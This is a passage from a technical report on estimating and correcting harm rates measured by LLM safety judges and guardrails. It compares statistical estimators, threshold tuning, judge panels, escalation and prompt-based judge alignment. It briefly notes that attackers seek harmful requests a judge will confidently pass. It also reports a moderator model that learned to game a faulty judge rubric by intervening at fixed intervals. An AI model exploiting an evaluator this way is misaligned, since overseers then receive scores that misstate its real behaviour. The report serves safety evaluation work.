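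The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The tuned version of the method (PPI++ in the literature) is

harm rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the estimate from the untuned method. The value that minimises the variance is higher when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with the human labels, and is about 0.35 in the example.

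Suppose people find 8 harmful outputs in a sample of 200, or 4%, and the judge flags 20 of the 200, or 10%. Since the judge flags only 7.55% of the week's outputs, the sample probably has a higher proportion of harmful outputs than the week as a whole. The tuned estimate is therefore 4% + 0.35 × (7.55% − 10%), or about 3.1%.

With the best λ, the margin falls to ±2.0 points. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no verdicts, this estimate has the lowest possible variance in large samples. A developer can do better only by sampling the labels differently or by using more information, such as the judge's scores.

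The proof that the tuned estimate is unbiased applies when λ is chosen without using the labels. In practice, developers usually estimate λ from the same labels, and six harmful outputs are very few to estimate it from. They can instead take λ from an earlier period's labels. A poor choice of λ then reduces precision somewhat but doesn't bias the result.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

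A random sample of 200 contains only about 15 flagged outputs, although most of the harmful ones are among them. The developer can instead label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs, each drawn at random from its group, and combine the results in proportion to the size of the groups:

harm rate = flag rate × harmful share of flagged + (1 − flag rate) × harmful share of unflagged

In the example, this is 0.0755 × 0.358 + 0.9245 × 0.0032 = 0.027 + 0.003 = 0.030, or about 3%. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. The weights are essential because a simple average over the 200 labels would put the harm rate at about 18%. Other selective ways of drawing labels need weights too.

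The table compares the methods for the running example, where the judge has graded 10,000 outputs.

| Method | How the 200 labels are drawn | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 150 acceptable, 50 harmful | ±4.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, recommended split | 179 acceptable, 21 harmful | ±3.7 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | At random | ±3.1 |
| Human labels alone | At random | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | At random | ±2.0 |
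| Flagged and unflagged separately | 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | ±1.3 (nominal) |

These margins come from putting the true rates into the variance formulas, and they rely on a normal approximation that is rough for so few harmful outputs. For example, if people find 6 harmful outputs in 200, an exact 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, which extends much further above 3% than below it.

The last row is the most misleading. Only 30 of the 9,245 unflagged outputs are harmful, so a sample of 100 contains none of them 72% of the time. The estimated harmful share of the unflagged group is then zero, and so is its estimated variance. The developer would report a harm rate of about 2.7% with a margin of ±0.7 points, as if the judge were known to miss nothing. But even if all 100 sampled outputs are acceptable, up to 3% of the group could still be harmful at 95% confidence. That would add 2.7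 points to the harm rate, doubling it. If the sample contains one harmful output, the estimate rises to about 3.6% and the margin to ±1.9 points.

The error is serious with a worse judge. If the judge's sensitivity is 50%, it misses 150 harmful responses instead of 30. A sample of 100 unflagged outputs still contains none of the missed responses one time in five. The developer would then report a rate of 1.5%, with a margin of about ±0.5 percentage points, when the true rate is 3%.

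A developer who uses this method should therefore report the upper bound for the unflagged group whenever the sample contains no harm. To get that bound below one percentage point of the total, the developer needs about 280 labels from the unflagged group, all of them acceptable. A developer who can't collect that many and has no other evidence about what the judge misses is probably better off with a random sample and the tuned method.

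### When the harm rate changes

So far the labels have come from the same week as the outputs. Labels arrive slowly, though, and developers will want to reuse old ones. Suppose the developer calibrates when the harm rate is 3%, and it later doubles to 6% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flag rate rises to 10.1%. If the old labels happened to match the true rates at the time exactly, the methods would now give these results:

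| Method, with the old labels | Estimate when the truth is 6% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.0% |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 5.55% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3.9% |
| Flagged and unflagged separately | 3.9% |
| Human labels alone | 3.0% |

Only Rogan–Gladen gives the correct new harm rate. The harmful share of the flagged outputs is 36% at the old harm rate and 53% at the new one, so a developer who multiplies the new flag rate by the old share misses most of the increase. Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased in simulations that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75%.

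Every method except Rogan–Gladen therefore needs a new random sample whenever the harm rate may have changed. Rogan–Gladen can accumulate calibration labels, which partly offsets its poor performance at 200 labels. If 200 random labels arrive each week and the judge's error rates don't change, Rogan–Gladen's margin is about ±1.9 points after four weeks and ±1.2 after 12. The four-week margin is slightly narrower than the tuned method's margin from the current week's labels.

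A change in the harm rate is also easier to measure than the rate itself. When two weeks share one calibration set, an error in the estimated specificity shifts both weeks' rates by the same amount, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. If the harm rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, the corrected estimate of the fall is 1.5 points, with a margin of about ±0.8 points, even though each week's rate is uncertain by nearly four points.

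This correction depends on the judge's error rates staying the same as in the calibration, and a new version of the assistant can change them just by writing differently. Suppose the harm rate halves to 1.5%, but the new version's longer answers lower the judge's specificity from 95% to 92.5%. The flag rate rises to 8.7%, which the old calibration converts to a harm rate of 4.4%, so the developer would report a clear increase in harm. New kinds of attack can have a similar effect.

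*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. It compared how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro exam questions, using two other models as judges. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The other judge's values were 0.53 and 0.18. In one comparison that used the same calibration set for both models, the corrected difference was confidently negative although the true difference was positive. On mathematics questions, the judges' quality differed much less between the two models, and the estimates were relatively reliable.

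The error is larger with a weak judge, because the correction divides any mismatch by J, which is smaller for such a judge. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction made the comparison less accurate than using the raw verdicts. He recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the developer should not share the calibration. With few labels, an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the two values of J are equal, because it may also include large differences.

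When an assistant rarely produces harmful outputs, J is hard to measure because the sensitivity is estimated from only a handful of them. The specificity matters far more for the total, and 200 acceptable outputs from the new version are enough to estimate it to within about three points. A sample of that size would usually reveal a large drop, but it could easily miss the 2.5-point drop above.

### How many labels a judge can save

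With the tuned method, 200 human labels are worth about 284 used alone. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The running example shows why. For large numbers of graded outputs, the tuned method reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human labels and judge verdicts. Here that is 0.30, so each label counts for up to 1 / (1 − 0.30), or about 1.4 labels. The assistant's responses are acceptable 97% of the time, so the best judge that still falls under the limit is also right 97% of the time. Its 300 errors lower the correlation least if they are all false alarms, so that it catches all 300 harmful responses and wrongly flags another 300. The squared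 correlation is then 0.48, and each label counts for 1.94. As harm becomes rarer, this number approaches but never reaches two.

Dorner and colleagues were mainly concerned with the newest models, which may be better at their tasks than any available judge. The same limit applies to safety metrics because a well-behaved assistant is acceptable nearly all the time, and few judges agree with people that often. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the limit allows.

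The limit applies to labels drawn at random. Labelling flagged outputs at a higher rate can in theory do better than the limit, as the ±1.3 in the comparison does, but the developer then has to know that the judge misses few of the outputs it should flag.

A weak judge may barely reduce the need for human labels. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) evaluated systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, recognised 88% of the correct answers from one model but accepted 43% of the wrong ones. The evaluation started with 200 human-labelled answers. Adding 5,000 graded only by the judge narrowed the 95% interval for the share of correct answers from 12.5 points to 11.5 and hardly changed the average error.

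### Constrained maximum likelihood

With few calibration labels, Rogan–Gladen can use implausible error rates, such as a sensitivity of 100% because the judge caught three out of three harmful outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the error rates to a plausible range.

Shen and colleagues start with maximum likelihood. The developer has four counts from the labelled outputs (harmful or acceptable, flagged or passed) and two from the outputs that only the judge graded. A program searches for the harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make all six counts most probable. Without limits on the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, this method performs as well as tuned prediction-powered inference in large samples. Shen and colleagues then compute a 75% credible interval for both rates from the labelled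 outputs and restrict the search to those intervals.

Suppose a random sample of 200 outputs contains six harmful ones and 194 acceptable ones, and the judge flagged five of the harmful outputs and ten of the acceptable ones. The program could then use sensitivities from about 57% to 91% and specificities from about 92.5% to 96%. These intervals narrow as labels accumulate, so the limits matter most when there are few labels.

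The constraint introduces some bias, because a 75% interval will often exclude the true value. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. More labels reduce the variance but not the bias, so the constrained estimate is more accurate than the unconstrained one when labels are few and less accurate when there are many. At a harm rate of 3%, an error in the false-alarm rate causes about 32 times as much bias as an error of the same size in the sensitivity.

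In their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that treat all outputs alike. One test estimated a classifier's error rate on toxic comments, and another estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately raised the gains to about 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the unsafe responses, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If these gains carried over to the running example, a 9% reduction would narrow the tuned method's margin from ±2.0 points to about ±1.9, and a 30% reduction would narrow it to about ±1.7.

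The theory does not yet cover practical use of the method, in which the same labels produce both the estimate and the intervals. A developer could test the method by simulating a judge with known error rates and the expected number of labels, then counting how often the reported interval contains the true harm rate.

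## Adjusting the judge's scores and thresholds

Correcting the reported rate doesn't change the judge's individual verdicts. If the judge also produces scores, a developer can change its verdicts by converting the scores to probabilities and moving the threshold above which it flags a response. This usually takes fewer labels than rewriting or retraining the judge, but it can't fix a judge that ranks responses badly, because a conversion that always turns higher scores into higher probabilities keeps the responses in the same order.

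### Where the scores come from

A trained classifier produces a score directly. With a prompted language model as the judge, the developer can use the probability that it answers "harmful" as the score. This works less well if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has largely settled the answer by then. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 verdicts with reasoning per item from open models and used the share that gave each grade, but they found this too expensive for the commercial models.

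Asking the judge how confident it is costs less but works poorly. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two responses. On one dataset, its stated confidence was higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability the model assigned to its answer did somewhat better, at 64%.

### From scores to probabilities

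The usual methods start by converting the score *s* to log-odds, z = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and finish by converting back with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Method | Probability of harm | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 |
| Logistic (Platt) scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | Any step function that never decreases | Up to one per labelled output |

Temperature scaling moves all scores closer to 0.5 or further from it, but a score of 0.5 doesn't change and a score of 0.8 stays above 0.5. This is a serious limitation when harm is rare, because judges then tend to score acceptable responses too high. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores down. With a = 1 and b = −2, a score of 0.95 becomes a probability of 72%, 0.8 becomes 35% and 0.5 becomes 12%.

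Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve, so it can fit noise. Suppose eight outputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and people label the third, sixth, seventh and eighth harmful. The harmful output at 0.3 scores lower than two acceptable ones, so the method pools the three and gives each a one-third probability of being harmful. It gives everything below them a probability of 0%, based on two labels, and everything above them 100%, based on three.

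The number of harmful outputs matters more than the total number of labels. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each fitted number, which would mean about 20 harmful outputs for Platt scaling. In the running example, a random sample of 20 labels contains no harmful outputs more than half the time, and Platt scaling can't be fitted without any. A sample of 100 contains about three, so the estimated odds of harm could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, even if the developer fixes a at 1 and fits only b.

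Developers can get round this by fitting on a set with extra harmful outputs and then shifting the log-odds to match real traffic:

log-odds in traffic = log-odds in the set + ln[H/(1 − H)] − ln[S/(1 − S)]

Here H is the harm rate in traffic and S is the harmful share of the set. If half the set is harmful and the harm rate is 3%, the shift is −3.48, which lowers a fitted probability of 80% to 11%. The formula assumes that the harmful outputs in the set resemble those in traffic, which may not hold if they were taken from known cases.

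A developer with fewer than about 20 harmful outputs should probably fit at most one number. Isotonic regression is better left until there are hundreds of labels.

### What 20 to 320 labels gained

Maia Polo and colleagues tested a more general version of Platt scaling, called Bridge. It assumes that each response has a hidden score that determines how people rate it, and that the judge works from a distorted version of that score:

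judge's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ × features of the response

The features might include length or tone. The probability of each human grade depends on where the human score falls relative to a series of cutoffs. Nobody observes the human score, but the developer can work out the judge's score from the probabilities the judge gives each grade. The developer can then rearrange the equation and choose the β, γ and cutoffs that best predict the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts without features, only β and one cutoff remain, and the method is Platt scaling.

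The researchers fitted Bridge without features on 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 labels, drawing ten samples of each size. They used six judges and tested on BigGen Bench, where people rated responses on a five-point scale, and Chatbot Arena. Averaged over the judges, both Bridge and ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities beat the raw judgments on accuracy, calibration error and cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. Bridge never did worse than logistic regression and was clearly better on BigGen Bench. It probably benefited from having only five numbers to fit on a five-point scale, compared with about 20 for the logistic regression.

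Putting the labelled examples in the judge's prompt helped only slightly, but the test used just one judge, one split of the data and at most 80 examples.

These results are encouraging for judges that grade quality, but less so for judges that detect rare harms. Twenty quality ratings usually cover several grades, but 20 random safety labels may all be "acceptable".

Correcting for features such as length also takes more labels. All six judges rated long responses lower than people did, a bias that could matter when a new version of an assistant writes longer answers. But with only a tenth of the BigGen Bench data, fewer than 280 ratings, the researchers detected just 14% of the significant differences between judges' and people's ratings that they had found with all of it.

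### Moving the threshold when misses cost more

Suppose a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and count a false alarm as a loss of 1. If a response has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and letting it through has an expected loss of 10*p*. Blocking is better when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11, about 9.1%.

The next table divides the running example's 10,000 responses by score. The figures are invented, but they match the judge's known error rates at its current threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the total number of false alarms if the threshold were set at the bottom of each band.

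| Score | Harmful | Acceptable | Share harmful | Cost of this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 190 | 40 | 83% | 1,140 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 110 | 35% | 650 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 335 | 5.6% | 785 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 15 | 715 | 2.1% | 1,350 |
| Below 0.3 | 15 | 8,500 | 0.2% | 9,700 |

The developer should raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Among responses scoring between those values, the judge flags about 17 harmless ones for every harmful one, and missing a harmful response is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the developer should keep the threshold at 0.5.

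A few hundred random labels are too few to settle this choice. Only about seven of 200 would fall between scores of 0.5 and 0.7, and the developer would need about 170 labels from that band to distinguish a harmful share of 5.6% from the break-even 9.1%. Mistakes close to break-even add fairly little loss, however. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 results in a loss 135 higher than the best choice, whereas lowering it to 0.3 results in a loss 700 higher.

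The best threshold also depends on the harm rate. If the rate doubles to 6% and the score distributions of harmful and acceptable responses stay the same, about 11% of the responses between 0.5 and 0.7 are harmful, and the judge should flag them again. A guardrail facing many attacks should therefore usually block at a lower score than one handling ordinary traffic.

Moving the threshold changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a developer who corrects the reported rate has to estimate both again. At a threshold of 0.7, sensitivity is 83% and specificity is 98.5%.

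### Updating a severity scale as ratings arrive

Some judges grade harm on a scale, and may use the grades differently from people. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adapt an old method from educational testing to this problem and call it streaming quantile matching. It replaces each judge grade with the human grade at the same position in the distribution:

new grade = F_H⁻¹(F_J(judge's grade))

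For any grade, F_J is the share of labelled outputs that the judge graded at or below it, and F_H is the same share for human graders. The software only has to keep a running count of each grade.

With only 50 human labels, one more can change how a judge's grade is adjusted. Suppose the judge gave each grade from 1 to 5 to ten of the first 50 labelled outputs, while people gave 25 of them a 1, ten a 2, and five each a 3, 4 and 5. The judge graded 80% of the outputs 4 or lower, and people graded 80% of them 3 or lower, so a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. If both then give the next output a 4, those shares become 80.4% and 78.4%, and a 4 from the judge stays a 4.

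The method assumes that the labels are a random sample and that the judge ranks outputs roughly as people do. It doesn't compare the human and judge grades for each output, so it would match the two distributions even if the judge's grades were random. It also needs several grades or a continuous score, because with yes-or-no verdicts it either changes nothing or, if the judge flags less often than people do, turns every pass into a flag.

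Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets of quality ratings, with four main judges. Quantile matching reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and brought the judges' grade distributions 28% closer to the human ones. It ranked first overall, although one other method had a slightly lower error and another gave the same grade as the humans slightly more often. The correlation between the judges' rankings and the human ones was about 0.49 both before and after calibration.

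In Subasic and colleagues' tests, no method reached the target error on BiGGen Bench, whose grading instructions differ from item to item. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their method improved on the raw judge on the same benchmark. The two results are compatible because Subasic and colleagues used a different standard, a target set from the average error over all five datasets. A developer whose harm categories have different rules should probably calibrate each category separately, though this leaves even fewer labels for each calibration.

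The study also found that collecting a fixed 100 or 200 labels worked better than any of five rules for stopping once the error leveled off. At 100 labels, the typical error was about 9% above the lowest the method ever reached, and at 200 labels it was 5% to 6% above.

Matching the human distribution can give the wrong threshold for blocking. In the running example, it would flag the top 3% of scores, which is the right number of flags. But if harmful responses are evenly spread within each band of scores, about 85 of those flags are false alarms, and the judge misses about 85 harmful responses. The total cost is about 940, compared with 650 for the best threshold in the table.

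### When extra judges use up the labels

Combining several judges can also improve the scores, but the developer then needs labels to learn how much to trust each judge. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations of verdicts. With 200 labels, a developer who estimated the probability of harm separately for each combination would have fewer than two labels per combination on average. A weighted vote requires estimating only eight numbers, one for each judge and one for the overall level.

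*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared these approaches on four datasets, mostly of human preferences, using 20 to 800 labels to fit them. Simple combinations such as weighted votes had a lower error than the table of combinations in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of them. The next table gives the mean squared error when the most labels were used for fitting.

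| Dataset | Best single judge | Table of all seven judges' verdicts | Simple combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar | 0.219 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| SummEval | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| Arena100K | 0.234 | 0.245 | 0.232 |

On SummEval and Arena100K, the full table did worse than one judge, and the simple combination barely improved on it. The researchers also used between 500 and 1,400 human labels per dataset to get these results, some to choose the judges and others to choose the method. With only 16 or 64 labels, a simple method fixed in advance did better than one chosen by cross-validation in seven of the eight reported comparisons.

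The table is better when the right answer depends on how the verdicts interact. One test used artificial data in which the right answer depended on whether an odd or even number of six judges said yes, a pattern that few kinds of harm seem likely to follow. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 512.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the table method on 300 responses from JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks on language models. When they fitted it on 96 labels with all seven judges, 21% of the test responses had a combination of verdicts that had never occurred in the fitting data, compared with none when they used one judge. A developer with about 100 labels is therefore safer using one good judge or a simple vote, and adding a judge makes sense only if it improves results on the test set.

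### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

A developer can also accept the judge's verdict only when the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and send the remaining outputs to a stronger judge or a person. Jung and colleagues show how to set that threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate.

The developer sets a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. Starting with the most confident verdicts in the calibration set, the program counts how many disagree with the human label and computes an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the confidence threshold for accepting a verdict step by step, stopping before the bound on disagreement exceeds 10%. Meeting this target requires at least 22 labelled outputs among the accepted verdicts if none disagree, 38 if one does and 52 if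 two do. The search therefore has to start at a threshold low enough for at least 22 labelled outputs to exceed it.

In their experiments, Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5 judged the cases where Mistral-7B had low confidence, and GPT-4 judged what remained. The researchers measured confidence by prompting each judge several times with different people's labelled examples and checking how far the answers agreed. These models are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the judges are, and better judges would decide more cases.

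With 500 calibration labels and a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena, the system decided 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth of those decisions, and when it judged every comparison itself, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. When the threshold was set without the confidence bound, at the lowest level where GPT-4's observed disagreement was under the limit, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of splits.

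All of this concerns choices between two responses, as does SCOPE (2026), a later method by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad. Zhu and colleagues cite it as another way to let judges abstain with statistical control.

Overall agreement is a poor target when harms are rare, so the developer needs separate error limits for passes and flags. To show with 90% confidence that at most 1% of automatically passed responses are harmful, the developer needs 230 labelled passes, none of them harmful. A limit of 0.5% requires 460.

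In the running example, a developer might automatically pass responses that score below 0.3, block those that score 0.9 or above, and send the 1,255 in between for review. Crowdworkers who labelled excerpts unaided took an average of 54 seconds on each. At that rate, one person would need about 19 hours a week to review the responses. If a stronger judge could reliably decide four fifths of them, the rest would take about four hours. The 15 harmful responses that score below 0.3 would still pass without review.

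The reviewers would also get the harder cases. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons that the judges decided, compared with about 82% on those the judges left undecided.

The guarantee covers the average agreement over all accepted verdicts. Agreement can be much lower for one language or one kind of harm, and one calibration in ten may miss the target. The guarantee also assumes that future outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from some models and evaluating on responses from others. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it decided slightly fewer cases. Attackers are a harder test because they look for harmful requests that the judge will confidently pass, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks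 missing from the calibration set.

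## Teaching the judge through examples and rules in its prompt

Moving the threshold can't fix a judge that scores many harmful responses below acceptable ones. If the judge is a prompted language model, the developer can instead try to change the judge's criteria by putting human corrections in its prompt. Some methods store the corrected cases, others store general rules written from them, and some store both. The corrections take effect within minutes, and the developer can read them and delete any that make the judge worse. Much of the evidence that these methods work comes from the companies that sell the tools.

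### Corrections stored as examples

Galileo, whose product Cisco now sells as Splunk Agent Observability, began with the simplest method. A reviewer who disagreed with a verdict wrote a critique of the judge's explanation. A language model turned the critique into a worked example, which the software added to the judge's prompt for every later verdict.

Galileo claimed in *Introducing Continuous Learning with Human Feedback* that five annotated records could be enough to adapt a judge, and that accuracy typically rose by 20% to 25%. It cited internal benchmarks but published neither the data nor the number of test cases. It also didn't say whether the gain was in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy, so a 20% gain for a judge that was right 70% of the time could mean 90% or 84%.

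Galileo recommended running the updated judge on the same data to see whether the problem had gone away, but this gives little evidence about how the judge will do on new outputs. Galileo also warns in its documentation that an example typically fixes only the kind of error it shows, so reviewers have to supply at least one example for each kind of error.

The prompt also could hold only the 15 most recent examples. This caused forgetting, as Lacey acknowledges in *Your Evals Are Wrong 20% of the Time*, which announced Autotune as the replacement. If reviewers submitted 20 corrections for one error and then 20 for another, the first 20 dropped out of the prompt. In tests designed to provoke the problem, the judge's accuracy went up and down as old mistakes returned.

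Autotune uses all the corrections to rewrite the judge's instructions. According to Lacey, rewriting alone did at least as well as rewriting combined with examples. With five corrections, the judge's F1 rose from 0.87 to 0.97 for classifying abstentions, and from 0.67 to 0.84 for judging whether answers stuck to the material supplied. Lacey gives no test-set sizes or margins of error, and gains of this size could be due to chance if the test sets were small. Galileo also chose datasets on which the original judge had plenty of room to improve.

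Going from five corrections to 48 made little further difference, possibly because the original instructions misstated the definition in just one or two ways and five corrections were enough to reveal them. A harm category with a dozen unrelated kinds of error would probably need more corrections.

Reviewers' reasons matter more when they are used to write the judge's instructions. Galileo's *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Metrics with Autotune* advises against writing only "This should be flagged". Its example of a good correction explains that the response recommended a specific dose of ibuprofen without a medical disclaimer. An explanation like this needs little change to become a rule in the judge's prompt.

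### Programs that search for better instructions

Prompt optimisers rewrite a judge's instructions by trial and error. The developer supplies labelled outputs and a formula for scoring the judge. The program then generates new prompts, tests them on the labelled outputs and keeps those that score well. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared five of these programs:

- GEPA gives a language model a record of the judge's work and asks it to revise the instructions. It keeps several versions at a time, including some that do best on only part of the data.
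- SIMBA adds either a new rule or new examples at each step.
- Rubric Synthesis, which Kleinkop and colleagues wrote themselves, has a stronger model draft 12 scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one. It tests all 12 alongside the current rubric and keeps the best.
- The other two programs leave the instructions alone and search for the best set of examples to add.

The researchers tested the programs on online-shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Repeatedly rewriting the judge's prompt could restore its agreement with people after conditions changed, but no program was best in every setting. The programs also had better labels than they would get in practice, because each rated turn came with the average of three people's scores, available immediately.

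Optimisers often use far more than five labels. *WER is Unaware* (2025) used GEPA to write instructions for a judge that rates how badly speech-recognition errors distort the clinical meaning of a conversation. Two clinicians labelled 298 examples, with 218 used for training, 30 for validation and 50 for testing.

A safety developer can count a missed harm as ten false alarms in the scoring formula, so that the program doesn't raise accuracy by passing everything. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) similarly weights errors unequally when sorting research papers. It uses the resulting score only for tuning and recommends reporting ordinary measures, such as precision and recall, on records kept out of the search.

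Better instructions can also make judges agree more with each other. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0.00 with the original prompt, because the smaller model put every case in the same class. With a prompt from GEPA, kappa rose to 0.745. The original prompt was evidently too vague. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so a developer still has to compare their labels with human labels.

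People can also rewrite the rubric themselves, and they may notice something in the disagreements that a program would miss. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) trained a language model to moderate group discussions, using a judge. With the first rubric, the judge's ratings agreed with people's at a kappa of only 0.29. The researchers read the disagreements and noticed that annotators considered the state of the discussion before rating any intervention. They rewrote the rubric to reflect this and added firm limits, such as a maximum content score of 2 out of 5 for a comment that misdescribed the discussion. Kappa rose to 0.70 on 50 decision points, but these appear to be the same points that guided the rewriting, so the figure is probably too high.

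By then, the moderator had already learned from the faulty rubric to step in once every set number of turns, which no annotator had endorsed. Developers should therefore correct a judge before training a model against it.

### MemAlign's rules and retrieved cases

MemAlign, which Databricks developed and added to MLflow, adjusts judges by storing both rules and cases. According to Databricks' *MemAlign*, an expert reads some of the judge's verdicts and comments on them in ordinary language. A language model then extracts general guidelines from the comments, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language." The guidelines go into what Databricks calls semantic memory, and the cases themselves, especially those the judge got wrong, go into episodic memory.

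When a new output arrives, the software adds every guideline to the judge's prompt, but only the stored cases that most resemble the output. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* lists five cases as the default. Selecting cases this way keeps the prompt short as more accumulate, and a case about self-harm won't take up space when the judge is evaluating a request about malware. If an expert's comment turns out to be wrong, the developer can remove it along with the guidelines that came from it.

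Databricks compared MemAlign with three optimisers, GEPA, SIMBA and MIPROv2, using up to 50 examples from each dataset for teaching and the rest for testing. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. On ten datasets of detailed quality criteria, MemAlign learned from the examples in about 40 seconds for $0.03, while the optimisers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. MemAlign adds 0.8 to 1 second to each later verdict because it has to search the stored cases. This delay hardly matters for a weekly safety metric, but users would notice it in a guardrail that checks each response before they see it.

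The savings are clearer than any gain in accuracy. MemAlign did best on the examples it had learned from, often scoring above 90% while the optimisers stayed in the 70s or 80s, but it had stored those examples and could retrieve them. On new examples, it beat the optimisers at judging whether answers were correct and roughly tied with them on everything else, including safety.

The safety data, from the company Flo Health, consisted of questions and answers that medical experts had rated on 12 criteria. This dataset is the most relevant to this report's subject, and MemAlign did about as well on it as the alternatives.

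Databricks also reports visible improvement after two to ten examples, mainly on answer correctness and the detailed quality criteria. The judge started lower on comparisons between two responses and needed five to ten examples to catch up. In a smaller test on one criterion, written comments were slightly more useful than bare labels for the first five examples, but the difference then narrowed. A developer with very little expert time should therefore ask experts to explain their labels.

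In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, another Databricks team, used MemAlign on judges of machine-learning code. Experts graded 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 on nine criteria. The team taught the judges on three quarters of the notebooks at a time and tested them on the remaining quarter. The judges improved significantly on three criteria, all of which had started with large errors. For the handling of missing data, the average error fell from 0.474 to 0.053. Not every notebook had missing data to handle, and those figures would fit a sample of only 19.

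The margins of error are also probably too narrow. To see how much the results varied, Nosov and colleagues describe drawing 100 notebooks at a time, with repeats, from the 50 they had. Drawing twice as many notebooks as were in the original set would make the margins about 30% too small. The three large gains would probably still exceed the wider margins.

The vendor tested its own product in both studies. The second is more useful to a buyer because it reports what went wrong. On data exploration, where the experts disagreed most with each other, the judge's error rose by 0.13, though the increase could be due to chance.

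### Learned numbers instead of words

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning puts extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the text. These vectors don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, until the model is more likely to give the grades that people gave. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits open models better than commercial ones.

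Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained 32 soft-prompt vectors for each of four open models on each of three criteria: bias, toxicity and personalization. In all 12 combinations, the vectors raised agreement with people above what the same model achieved with a short written rubric. Qwen 3.5 9B with soft prompts agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria.

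Few developers with a small supply of labels could train a soft prompt this way, because the training set contained 9,615 chatbot responses, each rated by three people. The results provide no evidence that a few hundred responses would be enough. Developers also can't read a soft prompt to see what it has learned, and they will probably have to train a new one when the judge model changes.

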